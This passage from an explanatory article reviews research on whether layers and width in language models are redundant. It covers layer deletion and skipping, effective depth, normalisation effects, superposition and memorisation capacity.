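The loss of language models keeps falling as they grow wider and deeper, so a unit or layer can be called redundant only if some rise in loss is acceptable, or only for some tasks. Most of the evidence concerns layers, because the architecture of these models makes a layer easy to remove.

### Why a residual layer is easy to switch off

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each made up of attention heads and a feed-forward network. Every layer adds its output to the numbers it received:

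xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ).

Each layer adds its output to a running total x, called the residual stream. A layer with zero output leaves x unchanged, so training could switch off a surplus layer by shrinking some of its weights, which weight decay does anyway.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, use the same equation to explain when a layer can be deleted after training. The final stream is the original input plus the outputs of all the layers. Deleting a layer removes one term, but it also changes the input of every later layer. The damage should be small if the layer barely changed the stream's direction. For example, if the stream has length 10 and a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 1, the stream turns by about 6 degrees.

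### What deleting layers damages

Gromov and colleagues found the block of layers whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions, deleted it, and briefly fine-tuned the remaining layers. Llama-2-70B could lose about half of its 80 layers before its accuracy on MMLU collapsed. Accuracy collapsed when 45% to 55% of layers were removed from the Llama-2 models, 35% from Mistral-7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from the Qwen models.

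Many layers appear to be idle from these numbers, but other results in the same paper are evidence against this. After fine-tuning, the loss on ordinary text rose steadily with the number of deleted layers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell as soon as any layers were deleted.

Later tests of reasoning showed much more damage. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) deleted layers from Qwen3-8B in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*. The model's MMLU score declined gradually, but its accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems that take thousands of tokens to solve, dropped sharply after one deletion and was close to zero once 10% of the layers were gone.

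The experiments also varied how many tokens Qwen3-8B could use for reasoning. With one layer removed, the model still did better when it had more tokens, but with two or three removed, extra tokens hardly helped. Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions recovered part of the lost accuracy, but the gap to the original model still widened as the token limit rose. In a second model, deleting a single layer caused repetitive loops, in which the model restated the same deduction or kept expressing doubt about a correct answer.

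Such loops are only part of the explanation. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Deleting a single layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B made many of these answers wrong, even though the model did not have to generate a long solution. Deleting other layers had much less effect, and removing some had almost no effect on any of the tests.

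Shrestha and colleagues also removed a quarter of the layers and fine-tuned the models on answers written by the original models. Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks that required writing out a solution. Fine-tuning every weight on GSM8K's own training problems did not fully restore accuracy on that benchmark. Llama's accuracy had fallen from 79.3% to 0.9% and recovered to 51.5%. Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. Mistral-7B, which started at 46.1%, recovered only to 11.3%.

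Much longer retraining might recover more of the lost performance. One public model, made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens, still reached only 23.9% on GSM8K after further fine-tuning. Shrestha and colleagues treat this result as suggestive because the model's developers used a different procedure throughout.

A deletion test shows that the trained model relied on a layer, but not that the task needs so many layers, because a shallower model trained from the start could have arranged its computation differently.

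### Skipping and swapping layers

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied what the layers of Llama 3.1 70B contribute. They ran the model on ten GSM8K problems, skipped one layer at a time, and measured how much the outputs of the later layers changed.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly affected later layers. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, but changed the model's next-token prediction about as much as skipping an early one did. The late layers therefore contributed to the prediction, but largely independently of one another.

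In a further test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only while the model processed the earlier part of a text, then examined its predictions for the tokens that followed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network now had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. The late layers seem to adjust the probabilities for the next token rather than compute intermediate results that the model can use later. The other Llama models and the smaller Qwen 3 models behaved similarly, but Qwen 3 32B used all its layers. Its early layers mostly collected information separately, and the model began to combine it around layer 40.

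Harder problems did not make the models use more of their depth. The researchers also trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative position matched best, as if the larger, deeper model carried out the same computation in smaller steps. They trained these maps on only this one pair of models.

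Language models also tolerate some reordering of their layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without fine-tuning.

Robustness to swapping is weak evidence that layers are idle, because small updates nearly commute even if the network depends on both. Suppose the stream is a single number x, one layer adds 0.1x and the next adds 0.1x². Starting from 1, the result is 1.221 in this order and 1.21 in the other. Swapping the layers changes the result by only 0.011, whereas deleting either one changes it by more than 0.1.

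### Effective depth and model size

If training used only the layers a task needs, larger models might leave a growing share of their layers unused. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tested this on Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined effective depth as the point where a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction, and located this point in three ways:

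- Direction: where the layers' outputs switch from opposing the current direction of the stream to reinforcing it.
- Divergence: where the prediction one could read from the stream has come within half the maximum distance of the final one.
- Overlap: where the five most likely tokens first share more than 30% with the final five.

The table shows the share of layers up to that point for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K.

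| Parameters | Layers | Direction | Divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

The share stayed roughly stable by the first measure and rose slightly by the other two. By the first measure, the number of layers before the transition grew from 21 in the smallest model to 47 in the largest, and the number after it grew from 7 to 17. The additional layers were therefore not simply left unused at the end.

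The exact size of the share means little because it depends on the measure used. The measures can also be unstable. Measured by divergence, one 1.5-billion-parameter model had an effective depth of 7% on GSM8K and 89% on AIME24. Overall, Hu and colleagues found no consistent difference between easy and hard tasks, or between ordinary models and those trained to write long chains of reasoning.

Effective depth is not the counterpart of effective width, because layers beyond the effective depth still change the prediction.

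### Similar layers can lower the error by averaging

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, suggest that surplus layers stay active. They measured how far each layer turned the residual stream in the Pythia, Qwen-2.5 and OPT models. The first and last layers usually turned it a lot, and most of those in between turned it by similar small angles. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, this pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. For the rest, mostly the first tokens of documents, the residual stream stopped changing early.

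In deeper models, each middle layer made a smaller change, with the average angle falling roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. If training had switched off the spare layers, a few layers would still make large changes and the rest would make almost none.

To see how depth affects the loss, Liu and colleagues fitted the formula

L = cₘ/m^αₘ + cₗ/ℓ^αₗ + c_D/D^α_D + L₀

to 203 results from the Chinchilla language models. Here m is the width of the residual stream, ℓ the number of layers, D the number of training tokens, and L₀ the loss that would remain however large these became. The fitted exponents were 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.98 ± 0.08 for width. Both are compatible with 1, which would mean that doubling the depth halves the part of the loss that depends on depth. Leaving out the first and last layers, which behave differently, gave a depth exponent of 1.1 ± 0.2.

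The depth exponent is uncertain. If it is 0.9, doubling the depth would leave 54% of the depth-dependent loss, and if it is 1.5, doubling would leave only 35%. The Chinchilla models also tend to be deeper when they are wider, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Liu and colleagues chose the form of the equation to match earlier theory and observations, and they left out the 40 results with the highest loss because those results did not follow the equation.

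Averaging would explain an exponent of 1. Suppose the layers together have to change the residual stream by 1, and each of ten layers contributes 0.1 with an independent random error of 0.05. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total error is 0.05 × √10, or about 0.16. With 40 layers, each contributes 0.025 with an error of 0.0125, and the total error is 0.0125 × √40, or about 0.08. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so using four times as many layers halves the error and cuts this part of the loss to a quarter.

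The layers would then resemble the clones that Doimo and colleagues found in wide image classifiers, in that the network can lose some of them without failing, but each makes the result more accurate.

Layers could also approximate a smooth path in small steps, as a computer does when it calculates the orbit of a planet. Each of ℓ steps then has an error proportional to 1/ℓ². If these errors are independent, their sum is proportional to 1/ℓ^1.5, and the loss to 1/ℓ³. Adding layers would then reduce the loss much faster than it does in the fit.

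Liu and colleagues tested both predictions with students of 6 to 48 residual layers and teachers of 128. When all the teacher's layers had the same weights, which makes its path smooth, the exponent rose from about 1 early in training to about 3 at the end. When the teacher's layers had independent weights, the exponent stayed near 1, and the students' layers made small, even and nearly uncorrelated changes, much like those in language models. An exponent near 1 does not by itself rule out a smooth path, since an incompletely trained student also gave 1 on a smooth path. The researchers acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same pattern.

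Liu and colleagues suggest that layers form groups with different functions, and that averaging happens within each group rather than equally across all layers. In a model completing "The Space Needle is in downtown", an earlier group of layers seemed to retrieve information about the building and a later group seemed to extract the city. A function that only one or two layers perform would have little protection against deletion, which could explain why deleting one particular layer can ruin a model's arithmetic.

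The fitted exponents also suggest why designers keep adding layers even though each contributes so little. Parameter count grows in proportion to depth but to the square of width, so halving the depth-dependent loss takes about twice as many parameters, while halving the width-dependent loss takes about four times as many. The best use of a growing budget is to increase depth and width in proportion.

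### How normalisation weakens late layers

The small contribution of late layers may result from the architecture rather than from a lack of work for them to do. Most language models use Pre-LN, which normalises the stream before each layer reads it:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(LN(xₗ)).

Layer normalization (LN) rescales a layer's input to a standard size, so the layer's output does not automatically grow with the residual stream. But the stream gets longer as outputs accumulate. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the stream has a typical length of √L after L layers. An output of length 1 then turns the stream by about 27 degrees after 4 layers, but by only about 7 degrees after 64.

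A late layer would need a much larger output to have the same influence as an early layer. It could learn larger weights to produce it, but *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that weight decay discourages this. In a deep model, weight decay can thus keep a late layer's influence small even when a larger influence would be useful.

Sun, Song and colleagues argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) that Pre-LN is the main cause of weak late layers. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the variance of the residual stream grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. If growth were exponential, late layers would do little more than pass on their input. The theorem does not show that growth is exponential in practice, and it does not imply that late layers do so little if growth is linear.

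Their most direct evidence comes from two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalised. In the Pre-LN model, deleting most of the layers after the first made little difference. In the Post-LN model, which normalises the stream after adding a layer's output, deleting early layers did less harm than deleting late ones. The placement of normalisation therefore influenced which layers contributed least, but neither model used all its layers equally. Deep networks are also harder to train with Post-LN.

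Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the normalised input of layer ℓ by √ℓ to slow the growth of the residual stream. It reduced the loss in models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that it concentrated computation in earlier layers instead of making later ones more useful. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training used more of their depth.

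A fairer test of depth holds the number of parameters fixed. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ten architectures with about 400 million parameters each, making the models narrower as they became deeper. They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. Two of the designs change how layers pass on information. Hyper-connections mix several residual streams, and full attention residuals let each layer draw selectively on the outputs of all earlier layers.

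| Design | Loss with 16 layers | Loss with 32 layers | Strong effects of skipping | Strong effects of swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% | 8% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% | 35% |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% | 46% |

The last two columns cover pairs of layers in the last three quarters of the 32-layer models. They show how often skipping one layer changed the other's output by more than 45%, and how often swapping the two changed the loss by more than 15%.

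The Pre-LN model did slightly worse when parameters were moved from width to depth, while both new designs improved up to 70 layers. Their late layers also depended more on one another than the Pre-LN model's did. All three designs had the same training data, so a lack of anything more for extra layers to learn from that data cannot by itself explain why the Pre-LN model's late layers were nearly interchangeable.

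Other results agree. *SiameseNorm* (2026), which combines the two placements of normalisation, made a model more sensitive to deleting any layer. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), Pre-LN models stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, but a design with a wider residual stream improved almost steadily up to 512. LayerNorm Scaling also failed to help in that paper, and the loss rose beyond 96 layers.

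In larger models, with 1.6 billion parameters, those using full attention residuals still improved with depth, but those using hyper-connections showed no clear gain. Deeper models also need more memory and run less efficiently than shallower ones with the same number of parameters. Greater dependence between layers does not make every layer essential. With hyper-connections, as with Pre-LN, deleting a single layer after the first usually reduced accuracy on a set of science questions only modestly.

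### Superposition and the use of width

Language models seem to have too little width rather than too much. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the language of a text or the name of a city. If each feature had its own unit, a layer with 1,000 units could represent only 1,000 features. Under superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in the space of its units' activities. The toy model described earlier does this when it stores six inputs in two numbers.

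A layer with two units can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, measuring the activity along its direction gives 1, and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so the network recovers the correct value for all three features. If two features are present, they interfere, and measuring along either of their directions gives 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are present at once.

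Wider layers have much more room for features whose directions overlap only slightly. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If ten other features are present in a stream of width 1,000, the variance of the interference is about 10/1,000, so the typical error is about 0.1. Doubling the width to 2,000 halves the variance.

When a language model has more features than dimensions, an extra dimension can separate the features better and lower the loss, so gradient descent favours using it over leaving it idle. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, silencing half of them would double the variance of the interference between features. A dimension that exactly duplicated another would be wasted in the same way. When a student network already fits its teacher exactly, however, extra units can't lower the loss any further.

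If interference causes the width-dependent part of the loss, that part should fall as 1/m, which agrees with the fitted width exponent of 0.98 ± 0.08. Other theories also predict a power law in width, so this agreement does not prove that interference is the cause.

Csordás and colleagues give another reason why width may be scarce. If late layers work independently, the information they all use has to be in the residual stream at the same time. A model that made better use of its depth could replace old information with intermediate results and might work with a narrower stream.

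The superposition argument applies most directly to the residual stream, which all layers share. Feed-forward units can still die because of how training proceeds, as the earlier examples show, even if the model could have used them to represent more features.

Superposition also complicates tests that delete single units. If a unit contributes slightly to thousands of features, deleting it causes a small error in each. A coarse test may miss these errors, making the unit look idle even though the model uses it all the time.

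### How much capacity trained models use

Researchers can also measure capacity without looking at individual units. In 2025, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 450 megabytes for a model with one billion parameters.

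A capacity of about 3.5 bits per parameter is far less than the 16 bits typically used to store each parameter, but the difference does not mean that most parameters are idle. Doubling the precision of the stored weights raised the capacity only to about 3.8 bits. The result shows how much a model can memorise when the data exceed its capacity, but not how much of that capacity a model trained on ordinary text uses or which units hold the information.

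Quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer bits after training, tests how much a trained model depends on their exact values. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2024 that the same rounding did more damage to models trained on more data. Longer training seems to make a model less tolerant of changes to its weights. But rounding changes all the weights at once, so greater damage does not show that more units are in use.

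Heavily trained models may also be harder to prune. Gromov and colleagues suggested this as one reason why the smaller models in their study tolerated fewer deletions, since small models often train on more data relative to their size. However, their larger models were also deeper, so they could lose more layers. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to delete layers from the same model at different stages of its training.
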